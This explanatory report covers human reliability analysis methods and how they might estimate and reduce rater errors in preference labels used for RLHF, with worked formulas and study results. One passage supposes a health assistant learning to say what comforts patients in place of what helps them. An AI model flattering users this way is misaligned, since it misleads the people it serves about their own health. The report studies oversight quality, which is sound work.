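# Human reliability analysis and rater error in human feedback for AI

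## Human raters, preference labels and human reliability analysis

Developers train and check AI models partly using human judgement. Raters are people paid or asked to judge AI outputs or other data. They record, for example, which of two answers is better, whether a statement is true, or whether a reply breaks a safety rule. They get some of these judgements wrong, and they probably make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, or working with hard material or a poor interface.

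Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of engineering methods for identifying human errors, estimating their probability and reducing them. It was developed for weapons assembly and nuclear power plants, where workers calibrated gauges and opened valves. Rating AI outputs is a different kind of work, and how far the methods apply to it is an open question.

### How a preference label trains a model

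A preference label is a record of which of two or more AI outputs a rater judged best. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which a language model generates two answers to one query and the rater picks one. Suppose a user asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together. Answer A is correct but a little dry, while answer B is friendly but leaves out a dangerous interaction. The rater picks A, which adds one row to the training data containing the query, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

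Training needs scores for far more outputs than people can read, so developers use the labels to fit a reward model, a second model that can score any output. The usual kind rests on the Bradley–Terry formula for paired comparisons, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. Each answer has a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

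$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater picks A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. With scores of 2 and 1, a label for A adds 0.31 to this quantity and a label for B adds 1.31.

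Each label moves the score gap toward the rater's choice, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the other choice. At a gap of 1, a label for A widens the gap with a weight of 0.27, and a label for B narrows it with a weight of 0.73, so one accidental click on B cancels nearly three correct clicks on A. If raters choose A 73 times in 100, these effects balance and the gap stays at 1. That gap could mean that A is only slightly better, or that A is plainly better and about a quarter of the raters were not paying attention. The formula does not distinguish these cases, because it has no term for how long the rater spent, how late in the shift it was or how hard the text was to follow.

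The reward model is then used to train another model, which generates answers for the reward model to score. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the answering model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) notes that some newer methods skip the reward model and optimise directly on the preference data. These methods start from the same labels, so they inherit the same errors.

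### Where human judgement still enters

People now supply a smaller share of this feedback than they did a few years ago. When a task has a checkable answer, such as a program that must pass tests, developers can reward the model automatically. For much of the rest, they have another AI model compare the responses. Cost explains much of this shift. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one AI judgement costs less than a cent.

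AI judges have replaced some human judgement, but more of it has shifted to other tasks. People write the lists of principles, and some of the scoring rubrics, that AI judges apply, and their supervision also improves the critiques that models write of other models' work, according to *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026). *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* notes that human feedback also underlies safety classifiers, evaluation benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Lambert describes pipelines that send most comparisons to an AI judge and the challenging ones to humans. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) similarly recommends reserving scarce expert effort for the difficult cases in large-scale data labelling.

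If that is the pattern, the work left to people is harder on average than before, and error rates from the earlier work are probably too low for it. A mistake in a rubric also spreads further than a mistake in a label, because an AI judge repeats it on every output it scores.

Outsiders mostly cannot tell how reliable the human raters are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections included no figures for agreement between raters. Agreement is a weak test of reliability because two raters can agree on the wrong answer, but it is the easiest one to run.

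Even at their best, raters cannot reliably judge some tasks unaided. For example, a rater may be unable to tell from reading a model's code whether it will run. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on such tasks. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes the idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is dependable. One method gives the rater an AI assistant. Another has two strong models argue opposite sides while the rater judges the debate. A person still makes the final decision in both methods, so that person's working conditions still matter.

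### Where human reliability analysis came from

*Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) dates human reliability analysis (HRA) to a 1962 symposium where Alan Swain, a human factors engineer at Sandia Laboratories, presented an early version of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Through the 1960s Swain and colleagues collected data on human performance, mainly to support the reliable assembly of nuclear weapons. They then applied the technique to power stations in WASH-1400, the 1975 US reactor safety study, and it became a standard part of American nuclear regulation after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A draft handbook appeared in 1980 and the final version in 1983. By 2009 reviewers had counted 39 HRA methods, and Boring regards all those after THERP as refinements of it or attempts to fix its shortcomings.

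HRA estimates the probability of human error for use in risk assessments. Engineers who assess the risk of a plant break a possible accident into a sequence of events, each of which can succeed or fail, and combine the probabilities. They can usually get the failure probability of a pump from engineering knowledge, but when an operator must open a valve, they need an equivalent number for the operator. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, also wanted readers to recognise equipment, procedures and working practices that make errors more likely, so that somebody could improve them.

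Their procedure has ten stages, which come down to three steps once the analyst has described the system and its tasks:

1. Identify the errors that could occur and the situations that make them likely.
2. Estimate how probable each error is, how likely it is to go unnoticed, and what follows if it does.
3. Reduce the errors by changing the system, then repeat the analysis on the changed version.

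The central quantity in human reliability analysis is the human error probability (HEP) for a given task under given conditions. It is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for that error. If raters label 1,000 pairs and get 120 wrong, the HEP is 0.12. According to Boring, the HEP for skilled actions is typically between 0.001 and 0.01.

This fraction is hard to measure in a power plant because serious events are rare, and researchers would have to watch many operators for a long time to see enough errors. Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that most of their figures were "derived data", extrapolated from more or less related tasks or based on their own best judgement. Decades later Swain told Boring it was disappointing that nobody had done the research to replace them, and said that the tables "were not written in stone". The fraction is easier to measure in labelling,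 because a large programme creates thousands of opportunities for error every day, and anyone who knows the right answers to a sample of the items can count the errors.

A performance-shaping factor (PSF) is a condition that raises or lowers the HEP. Swain and Guttmann divide these factors into external ones, such as working hours, rest breaks, written instructions and equipment layout, and internal ones, such as skill, motivation and expectation. They treat stress, whether from fatigue or the speed of the work, as a separate group. Much of their list would also apply to contract labelling, such as complexity, repetitiveness, feedback on results and the quality of the job instructions. Boring reports that methods use anywhere from one factor (the time available) to fifty. Methods also differ in how they turn factors into numbers.

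Swain and Guttmann define an error as an action outside the limits that the system can tolerate, with no suggestion of fault. They hold that most errors in a well-structured workplace come from the situation. In their example, a maintenance crew ignores a written procedure. An analyst who asks why nearly always finds that the procedure was inconvenient to use, whereas a manager might call the crew careless. The equivalent in labelling would be to look at the guidelines and the screen before dismissing the rater.

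### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists sort errors by where they arise between intention and action. A slip is a correct intention badly carried out. For example, a rater decides that A is better but clicks B. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a rater forgets to check the sources the guidelines say to check. A mistake is a wrong plan carried out as intended, as when a rater believes the friendly answer about the two medicines and deliberately chooses it.

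Swain and Guttmann drew a similar line between unintentional errors, such as operating the wrong control because its label resembles its neighbour's, and intentional ones, in which the operator does something incorrect while believing it to be right. (They exclude sabotage.)

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better-spaced buttons or a confirmation screen should catch slips, and a checklist should help with lapses. These won't help a rater who is sincerely wrong about the pharmacology, but more time, an expert, or a tool that looks up drug interactions might.

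How well HRA transfers to preference labelling probably depends on the type of error. Swain and Guttmann worked mostly on calibration, maintenance and selected control-room tasks, and Boring describes THERP, their method, as focusing heavily on errors of omission, such as skipping a step. Choosing the better of two essays involves few steps that a rater could skip, and most wrong preference labels are probably mistakes of judgement, for which the original handbook is least useful. Later methods give more attention to cognition and context.

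### The question, and one institute's version of it

Studies need to establish whether performance-shaping factors predict labelling errors and whether changing those factors reduces them. HRA estimates the probability of error for a class of labels made under stated conditions, such as long technical answers judged in under a minute at the end of a shift, not for individual labels. Its predictions can be tested by checking whether classes with a higher predicted HEP contain more errors. Even if they do, changing the factors might not reduce the errors. Labels that raters make quickly might be worse because haste causes errors, or because careless raters are also fast, and in the latter case a minimum time per item would achieve little.

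Both halves assume that a label can be wrong, which is debatable when the question is which of two poems is nicer. AISI deals with this in its agenda by assuming that outputs have a quality that someone could in theory know, even if it is not immediately apparent.

The agenda draws on cognitive science, not reliability engineering, but its first problem, "Systematic human error", is recognisably the same one. AISI lists reasons why raters might put errors into a training signal, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, and asks how to design the process to minimise the harm these do. Swain and Guttmann illustrate systematic error with a worker who repeatedly measures a length of pipe. If the instrument is miscalibrated, the errors all fall in the same direction instead of scattering around the true length. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human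 preference data are noisy but low in bias, while AI-generated preference data are low in noise but biased. AISI is worried about the bias that remains in the human data, particularly where raters lack task knowledge that the model has.

Several of AISI's questions are about working conditions, including whether raters ignore an AI assistant's advice or follow it without question, and whether auditors can stay alert for rare failures when nearly everything they see is fine. Swain and Guttmann worried about the same loss of alertness in operators who monitor panels on which almost nothing happens.

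AISI also asks whether giving raters more time to reflect helps or hurts, given that they would produce less data. Suppose a rater spends three minutes on each pair and gets 20% wrong. An hour yields 16 correct labels and 4 wrong ones. If six minutes per pair lowers the error rate to 15%, an hour yields an average of 8.5 correct labels and 1.5 wrong ones. The HEP has improved, but the reward model may be worse off with half the data, unless the errors that disappeared were all biased in the same direction. AISI also cites research on decision-making which suggests that the best policy is to decide quickly on both very easy and very hard choices, because extra thought gains little on either. AISI lists whether people do this when they judge AI outputs as an open question. If the research applies, a rule that added three minutes to every pair would add much of that time to pairs where it helps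 little.

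## How the methods calculate the probability of an error

An analyst estimates how often people will get a task wrong by starting from a nominal human error probability (HEP) and adjusting it for the performance-shaping factors present. The THERP handbook lists nominal HEPs for specific acts, such as misreading a meter or picking the wrong one of several similar displays, and the analyst has to find the entry most like the task. This works badly for tasks unlike anything in the tables. Four later methods, SPAR-H, HEART, CREAM and IDHEAS-ECA, start from broad kinds of task or mental activity instead, so an analyst can at least apply them to comparing two chatbot answers, although their developers designed them for industrial work.

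### SPAR-H

Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis (SPAR-H) is a simplified method derived from THERP. Its developers released the first version in 1995 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and revised the method in 1999 and 2005.

The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis has a nominal HEP of 0.01 and action one of 0.001. The word "diagnosis" is misleading, as Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, point out, because it covers all mental processing, from interpreting a confusing set of readings to simply deciding to act. Action means carrying the decision out, for example by pressing a button. Most tasks include both, so an analyst who leaves one out has to justify it. The two HEPs combine as the probability that at least one part goes wrong:

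$$P = P_{\text{diagnosis}} + P_{\text{action}} - P_{\text{diagnosis}} \times P_{\text{action}}$$

With nominal values, the total error probability is about 0.011. For a preference label, reading and choosing would count as diagnosis and clicking as action, so about ten in every eleven expected errors would come from diagnosis.

Next the analyst rates eight PSFs: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (including the interface), fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier. A factor stays at its nominal level, with a multiplier of 1, unless the analyst has enough information to judge it and believes it drives performance on this task. These are the multipliers for five of the factors in the 2005 version.

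| Factor | Level | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate | HEP = 1 | HEP = 1 |
| | Barely adequate | 10 | 10 |
| | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| | Extra | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Expansive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Complexity | High | 5 | 5 |
| | Moderate | 2 | 2 |
| | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| | Obvious diagnosis | 0.1 | – |
| Stress | Extreme | 5 | 5 |
| | High | 2 | 2 |
| | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit | HEP = 1 | HEP = 1 |
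| | Degraded | 5 | 5 |
| | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| Ergonomics and interface | Missing or misleading | 50 | 50 |
| | Poor | 10 | 10 |
| | Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| | Good | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of the other three factors, low experience multiplies the HEP by 10 for diagnosis and 3 for action, missing procedures by 50 for both, and poor work processes by 2 for diagnosis and 5 for action.

The definitions of the levels matter as much as the numbers. Fatigue from long hours belongs under fitness for duty, which has only one level between nominal and unfit. A rater who is a little weary at the end of a shift and one who has been up all night would both get a 5, as long as they could still do the work. Available time is barely adequate when it equals the time the task needs and expansive when it is more than twice that. Feeling rushed goes under stress.

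Whaley and colleagues repeatedly warn against counting one influence twice. For example, a complicated task takes longer and so leaves less spare time, and an analyst might record both complexity and time as problems. They advise counting only the main difficulty, unless each would cause trouble on its own.

The analyst then multiplies the nominal HEP by all the multipliers. Take a diagnosis that is moderately complex (2), made by a tired person (5) with barely adequate time (10). The product of the multipliers is 100, and 0.01 × 100 gives an HEP of exactly 1. If the task is highly complex instead, the product is 250 and the "probability" is 2.5. SPAR-H has a correction for this:

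$$\text{HEP} = \frac{\text{NHEP} \times \text{PSF}}{\text{NHEP} \times (\text{PSF} - 1) + 1}$$

Here NHEP is the nominal HEP and PSF is the product of the multipliers. For the highly complex task, the formula gives 2.5 ÷ 3.49, or 0.72. The formula multiplies the odds of an error (the chance of getting it wrong divided by the chance of getting it right) instead of the probability, so the result can never go above 1. It changes low probabilities only slightly. For example, a product of 10 gives 0.092 instead of 0.1.

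The 2005 worksheets call for the correction when three or more factors are negative. Whaley and colleagues instead tell analysts to apply it when the HEP would otherwise exceed 1. Under their rule, the moderately complex task above keeps its uncorrected HEP of 1 while the highly complex one drops to 0.72, so people appear more reliable on the harder task. Under the worksheet rule, the two values are 0.50 and 0.72, which puts the tasks in the right order.

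Finally, the analyst adjusts for dependence between errors and checks that the result is not below 0.00001. Whaley and colleagues defend this minimum by noting that men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour. An HEP much lower than the minimum would have to account for the chance of the operator dying. The minimum doesn't matter for labelling errors because they are far more common than that.

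### Where the SPAR-H multipliers came from

For twelve years, SPAR-H had no clear published account of where its multipliers came from. Boring and Blackman (2007) reconstructed their history in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. Blackman had helped write the first version of SPAR-H.

Most of the numbers are based on THERP. The nominal HEP for diagnosis is THERP's value for a control-room crew diagnosing an abnormal event within 30 minutes. The nominal HEP for action matches THERP's values for several simple errors, including operating the wrong switch by accident and misreading a digital indicator. The time multipliers follow THERP's HEPs for diagnosis, which fall from 0.1 after 20 minutes to 0.01 after 30 minutes, 0.001 after an hour and 0.0001 after a day.

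The developers based the complexity multipliers on the number of alarms. In THERP, an operator facing three simultaneous alarms has an HEP of 0.001, which became the nominal level for action. Four alarms double the HEP, so moderate complexity has a multiplier of 2, and six alarms give the multiplier of 5 for high complexity. For the interface, they compared clearly labelled valves (0.001) with unclearly labelled ones (0.01), which gave a multiplier of 10 for a poor interface. The multiplier of 50 for a misleading interface comes from controls that work the opposite way from what most people expect.

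The developers then used the same multipliers for diagnosis. This is a weak point in applying SPAR-H to labelling, where most of the predicted errors are in diagnosis. A tenfold multiplier for a badly designed rating screen would be based on how often people make errors such as turning the wrong valve. The time multipliers do come from diagnosis, but of plant faults, where new readings keep arriving and colleagues join in. It would be surprising if having more than twice the time needed to read two answers reduced a rater's errors a hundredfold.

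The multipliers for fatigue have even less evidence behind them. Boring and Blackman report that the developers found little evidence for distinct levels of impaired fitness, so in 1995 the developers set a single, deliberately pessimistic multiplier of 25. In 1999 they replaced it with the present levels, drawing on HEART, and set the multiplier for degraded fitness at 5, slightly higher than HEART's value. Most of the multipliers below 1, which lower the error probability when conditions are good, came from expert judgement with no direct link to THERP or to data.

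Boring and Blackman write that the approach "does not guarantee valid HEP estimates", and that the factors may not really multiply or act independently. Tracing SPAR-H's numbers back to THERP also gives them less support than it seems to, because Swain and Guttmann extrapolated or estimated most of the THERP figures. SPAR-H's numbers are probably best read as a rough ranking, by experienced people, of what leads plant operators to make errors.

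### HEART

Williams presented the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1986. It was meant for industry in general, and to reduce errors as much as to predict them, according to *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, a 2023 review for the NRC by Baweja, Coles and colleagues.

In HEART, the analyst first matches the task to one of nine generic task types, each with its own nominal HEP. The analyst then consults a list of 38 error-producing conditions, HEART's name for PSFs. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, from 1.02 to 17. The three strongest, in order, are unfamiliarity, shortage of time and a low signal-to-noise ratio (important information buried among irrelevant information). All the conditions make errors more likely, so HEART can't lower the HEP for a good interface, as SPAR-H does.

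A condition is seldom present in full, so the analyst also judges how far it applies, as a proportion *p* between 0 and 1. This scales the maximum multiplier *M*:

$$\text{HEP} = \text{nominal HEP} \times \prod_i \left[(M_i - 1) \times p_i + 1\right]$$

If *p* is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the condition has no effect. If *p* is 1, the condition has its full multiplier.

Suppose a worker has to restore a system to its original state by following a procedure, with some checking. HEART gives this type of task a nominal human error probability (HEP) of 0.003. The worker is inexperienced, which has a maximum multiplier of 3, and the analyst judges the proportion of that maximum effect that applies to be 0.4. The worker also underestimates the danger, which has a maximum multiplier of 4, and the analyst sets the proportion at 0.8.

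- Inexperience: (3 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 1.8
- Misjudged risk: (4 − 1) × 0.8 + 1 = 3.4
- HEP: 0.003 × 1.8 × 3.4 = 0.018

A more pessimistic analyst who set both proportions to 1 would get 0.036, and a more optimistic one who set both to 0.1 would get 0.005. Their estimates would differ by a factor of nearly eight even though they agreed about the task and about which conditions were present.

Analysts often treat the proportion as the strength of a condition, whereas Baweja and colleagues describe it as the likelihood that the condition exists. The arithmetic is the same either way, because a condition that is fully present 40% of the time has the same average effect as one that is always present at 40% strength. Treating the proportion as a likelihood could be useful for labelling, because a manager cannot easily measure how tired raters are as a proportion of maximum tiredness, but can count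 the share of labels that come from the last hour of a shift.

### CREAM

In the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), which Hollnagel published in 1998, the analyst first breaks the task into cognitive activities, such as observing or comparing, and works out which mental functions each one needs. This produces a profile of the task's cognitive demands. The analyst then picks the failure modes that are likely for those functions from a list of 13, each of which has a nominal probability. Comparing two long technical answers, for instance, depends heavily on interpretation, so the analyst would look mainly at interpretation failures.

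Conditions enter through nine "common performance conditions", which do the job of PSFs:

- adequacy of the organisation
- working conditions
- adequacy of the interface and operational support
- availability of procedures and plans
- number of simultaneous goals
- available time
- time of day
- adequacy of training and experience
- quality of crew collaboration

The analyst decides whether each condition improves performance, reduces it or makes no real difference, and counts the conditions in each group. A table converts the counts into one of four control modes, which describe how much control people have over what they are doing. People plan ahead in strategic control, the highest mode, while their next move is close to haphazard in scrambled control, the lowest. Tactical and opportunistic control are in between. The control mode determines a weight that adjusts the failure probabilities.

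Counting this way gives all nine conditions equal weight, so an awkward time of day matters as much as poor training. Analysts who want more detail can weight the conditions separately for each failure mode. They multiply the nominal probability of each likely failure by the weights, add the results, and cap the total at 1.

CREAM also has a rule for conditions that affect one another. The rating for working conditions, for example, depends on five other conditions, including available time and time of day. If at least four of those five reduce performance, the analyst should also consider marking working conditions as reducing it. Baweja and colleagues found no comparable rule in the other methods they reviewed, most of which assume that factors act independently. Problems with labelling conditions probably occur together. A vendor that pays by the item may well also have tired staff and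 rushed training, and someone who treated these as separate problems could easily misjudge their combined effect.

### IDHEAS-ECA

In 2006 the NRC's commissioners asked for a single human reliability model, or at least guidance on which one to use when. According to *Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions* (Franklin, Grasso and Levine, 2022), results differed significantly when different analysts used the same method or the same analysts used different methods. The differences could change a regulatory decision. The agency's staff reviewed the psychological literature, built a general framework, and from it developed the method in the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, which came out in its current form in 2022.

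The method divides human work into five functions:

1. Detection: noticing cues or gathering information.
2. Understanding: putting the information together to make sense of the situation.
3. Decision-making: evaluating options and making judgements.
4. Action execution: carrying out the decision.
5. Interteam coordination: working with other teams.

The analyst calculates a separate HEP for each function the task needs. Each HEP assumes that the earlier functions succeeded, so the HEP for decision-making assumes that detection and understanding both went well. In the example of the two medicines, a rater might fail to notice that answer B has no warning about the interaction (detection). A rater who notices might not realise that it matters (understanding), or might realise and still prefer B for its friendlier tone (decision-making). A rater who makes the right decision might still click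 the wrong answer (action). Interteam coordination would rarely apply to someone working alone.

The analyst next assesses 20 PSFs, in two groups. Three of them are base factors, which determine the starting HEP: whether the information is available and reliable, how complex the task is, and how familiar the situation is. The other 17 are modifiers, which scale the starting value up. They include the interface, training, procedures, interruptions, mental fatigue, time pressure and a number of physical conditions such as noise and heat. Good conditions get credit only by removing a penalty. For one function, the formula is:

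$$\text{HEP} = \left[1 - \prod_i (1 - \text{base HEP}_i)\right] \times \left[1 + \sum_j (\text{weight}_j - 1)\right] \div \text{recovery factor}$$

The first bracket is the probability that at least one of the three base factors causes a failure. If none of them is a problem, the analyst uses a minimum probability of 0.0001 for detection and action, or 0.001 for the other functions.

Complexity can raise these minimums greatly. For understanding, the base HEP depends partly on how many relationships a person has to hold in mind at once. It is 0.02 for two relationships, 0.045 for three, 0.1 for four, and 0.3 for more than four. Ambiguity in the key information gives a base HEP of 0.1. For decision-making, ambiguous criteria give 0.01, and conflicting goals, where choosing one blocks the other, give 0.14. Labelling guidelines that tell raters to reward both helpfulness and caution can create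 this kind of conflict.

The second bracket combines the modifiers. Each weight is a ratio, the error rate under the bad condition divided by the error rate without it. The NRC takes these from experiments and operating records where it can. The weights for mental fatigue and time pressure vary a good deal between functions:

| Condition | Detection | Understanding | Decision-making | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
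| Over 30 minutes of demanding, continuous attention | 2.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Over 4 hours of mentally demanding work | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Sleep deprivation | 2 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 2 |
| A sense of urgency | 2 | 2 | 1.15 | 3 |
| Rushing, so that people stop checking their own work | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Some of these weights are placeholders. The NRC uses 1.1 when the literature suggests that a condition does harm but gives no numbers, and 1.2 when there are performance data that the staff could not convert into error rates. The 1.2 for long hours in decision-making is therefore probably a placeholder, as is every weight in the table for staffing. A labelling programme could replace many of them with its own measurements. If its raters get 10% of test items wrong in the first hour and 12% in the fifth, and the items are equally hard, the measured weight for that programme is 1.2.

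Suppose a small part of the key information is missing in an understanding task (base HEP 0.05) and the person has to keep three relationships in mind (0.045). The formula's first bracket is 1 − (0.95 × 0.955), or 0.093. The person feels rushed (weight 2) and has been working on the task for more than four hours (1.5), so the second bracket is 1 + 1 + 0.5, or 2.5. Without any recovery, the HEP is 0.23. Multiplying the weights, as in SPAR-H, would give 3 instead of 2.5 and raise the HEP to 0.28.

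The recovery factor accounts for errors that people catch and correct in time. It starts at 1, which means no recovery, and a factor of 2 halves the HEP. The NRC gives no standard values. Analysts may use the factor only if people can go back to the failed step, have a cue that something went wrong, have someone responsible for noticing it, and have time left. Many raters would not meet the second condition, because nothing on the screen tells them that a submitted label was wrong.

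The base values already include the effect of people checking their own work or each other's, so adding a recovery factor for ordinary double-checking counts it twice. For raters who work alone with nobody checking, the base values include a benefit that is missing. The NRC's weight for missing or ineffective peer-checking is 10 for detection and action, but only a placeholder of 1.1 for understanding and decision-making.

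The functions then combine in the same way as the base factors, as the probability that at least one fails. Analysts treat running out of time separately. They estimate how long the task takes and how long people have, both as ranges, and calculate the probability *P*ₜ that the first exceeds the second. Franklin and colleagues apply this to a worker who has 60 seconds to get away from a leak of hazardous material. If *P*c is the probability of a cognitive error, the overall HEP is:

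$$\text{HEP} = 1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t)$$

Raters under a time limit can usually submit something before it expires, so haste would mostly affect *P*c, through the weights for urgency and rushing.

Like SPAR-H, IDHEAS-ECA can calculate a probability above 1, but it lacks SPAR-H's correction. For example, a base human error probability of 0.3 and modifiers that add up to 4 give 1.2. When Baweja and colleagues simulated combinations of factors, between about 1% and nearly 50% of the scenarios gave probabilities above 1, depending on which function was failing. They also found no other method that separates base factors from modifiers, and recommend collecting more data to justify the division. The result can exceed 1 when hard tasks are done in bad conditions, and such tasks may be a large part of the labelling left to people.

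### Fatigue, complexity, time and interface compared

Fatigue raises the probability of an error more in SPAR-H than in IDHEAS-ECA, while complexity raises it less. In SPAR-H, a tired rater is five times as likely to misjudge an answer. In IDHEAS-ECA, a rater who has concentrated for over half an hour, worked for over four hours, slept badly and is physically worn out has a combined weight of about 2 for understanding and 1.6 for decision-making. The most complex diagnosis in SPAR-H has an HEP of 0.05 if everything else is normal, compared with 0.3 for the most complex understanding task in IDHEAS-ECA. A labelling manager using SPAR-H would therefore shorten the shifts, while one using IDHEAS-ECA would simplify the comparisons or find raters who know the subject.

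SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA also treat the interface differently. In SPAR-H, a poor interface multiplies the human error probability (HEP) for diagnosis by 10. IDHEAS-ECA has interface weights for detection, understanding and action, but none for decision-making. For example, one weight is 3 when an important item does not stand out from a crowded background. If IDHEAS-ECA is right, a redesigned screen should help raters notice things and click correctly, but do little for those who have understood both answers and still prefer the worse one.

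| Method | Fatigue | Complexity | Time | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H | Part of fitness for duty: ×5 if degraded | ×2 or ×5; ×0.1 if the diagnosis is obvious | ×0.01 to ×10, or HEP = 1 if inadequate; felt pressure counts as stress | ×0.5 to ×50 |
| HEART | Among the 38 error-producing conditions | Mainly through the choice of generic task type | Shortage of time, second on the list of conditions | Several conditions, such as a low signal-to-noise ratio |
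| CREAM | Time of day; no separate condition for hours worked | Profile of cognitive demands; number of simultaneous goals | Available time, as one of nine conditions | Adequacy of the interface and support, as one of nine conditions |
| IDHEAS-ECA | Weights of 1.1 to 2.5, depending on the function | Base HEP of up to 0.3 | Weights of 1.1 to 10 for pressure, plus a separate probability of running out of time | Weights of 1.2 to 10; none for decision-making |

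## What counts as a labelling error and when errors cancel

To calculate a human error probability (HEP) for labelling, an analyst must first decide which labels are wrong. In a power plant, an error can usually be identified from the physics, as when a valve that should have been open was shut, but there is no comparable standard for deciding which of two replies to a grieving user is kinder. Even on factual questions, the number of errors depends on what the analyst compares the labels with.

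### Possible standards of correctness

One option is to compare each label with an expert's. A pharmacist can confirm that the friendly answer about the two medicines should have mentioned the interaction, so a rater who preferred it made an error. This works if the question has a factual answer and the experts agree on it. Experts also make mistakes, though, so an analyst will wrongly count some disagreements as rater errors.

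Another possible standard is the rater's own considered judgement, meaning the label the same person would give after a rest and with enough time to read both answers properly. By this standard a misclick is an error, but an unusual taste in poetry isn't. However, it misses sincere mistakes. A rater who has never heard of the interaction will still prefer the friendly answer after rereading it the next morning.

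An analyst could also wait for the outcome, such as whether the code ran or the patient recovered. Plant operators often discover their errors this way. This method is slow for labelling, the outcome often goes unrecorded, and a sensible choice can turn out badly by chance. Outcomes can also contradict what people sincerely like. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, warn that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting at the time instead of what helps them later.

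The choice of standard can change the error rate a great deal. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, applied two standards to VariErr, a dataset in which four raters decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The raters labelled 500 items and wrote an explanation for each label. Two months later they went back over everyone's labels and explanations in a blinded review. The fitted models imply that a typical rater departed from the consensus on about 18% of labels but later rejected only about 7% of their own. (The 7% is a rough figure. With only four raters, the confidence interval runs from about 2% to 21%.)

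Raters were much more likely to depart from the consensus on ambiguous items, but somewhat less likely to reject their own labels. This makes sense if an ambiguous sentence has several defensible readings, because raters then have less reason to judge their own labels wrong. An HEP for labelling therefore means little unless the analyst says whether errors are judged against the consensus or by the raters themselves.

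### Labels with no stable preference behind them

Comparing a label with the rater's considered judgement assumes that the rater has one. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often don't. They draw on survey research going back to Converse, who reported in 1964 that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four kinds:

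- **Non-attitude:** the rater has no preference and answers because the task requires an answer.
- **Constructed preference:** the rater puts a preference together on the spot from whatever stands out, and might put together a different one tomorrow.
- **Measurement artefact:** the label reflects a problem with the task, such as a question that the rater misread.
- **Genuine preference:** the label reflects a real view, which should stay much the same over time and under different wordings.

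They then looked for inconsistency in two datasets. One of these, PRISM, contains ratings of chatbot responses. In 136 of 683 cases (20%), the same rater scored near-identical items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 44 of these cases, the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

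These proportions are easy to overinterpret. The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the inconsistent cases but a much smaller share of all ratings. The sorting also depended on whether the content seemed to give anyone a reason to prefer anything. A random score for a greeting does little harm, because nobody relies on greetings to teach a model values.

The results from PluriHarms, in which 100 raters scored how harmful prompts were, are more worrying. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the raters' scores differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference.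 An HRA analyst might call it a failure of understanding, because someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor could easily mistake the second prompt for a question about efficiency. If that happened here, the prompt had a right answer and the rater's score of 0 was an error.

Inconsistent raters in PluriHarms also gave lower harm scores, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased in one direction and so won't average out. But the limits of the scale could explain at least part of the pattern. A strict rater who gives nearly everything a score above 90 has little room to be inconsistent, and so will look consistent whether or not they are careful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way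 would produce a better reward model.

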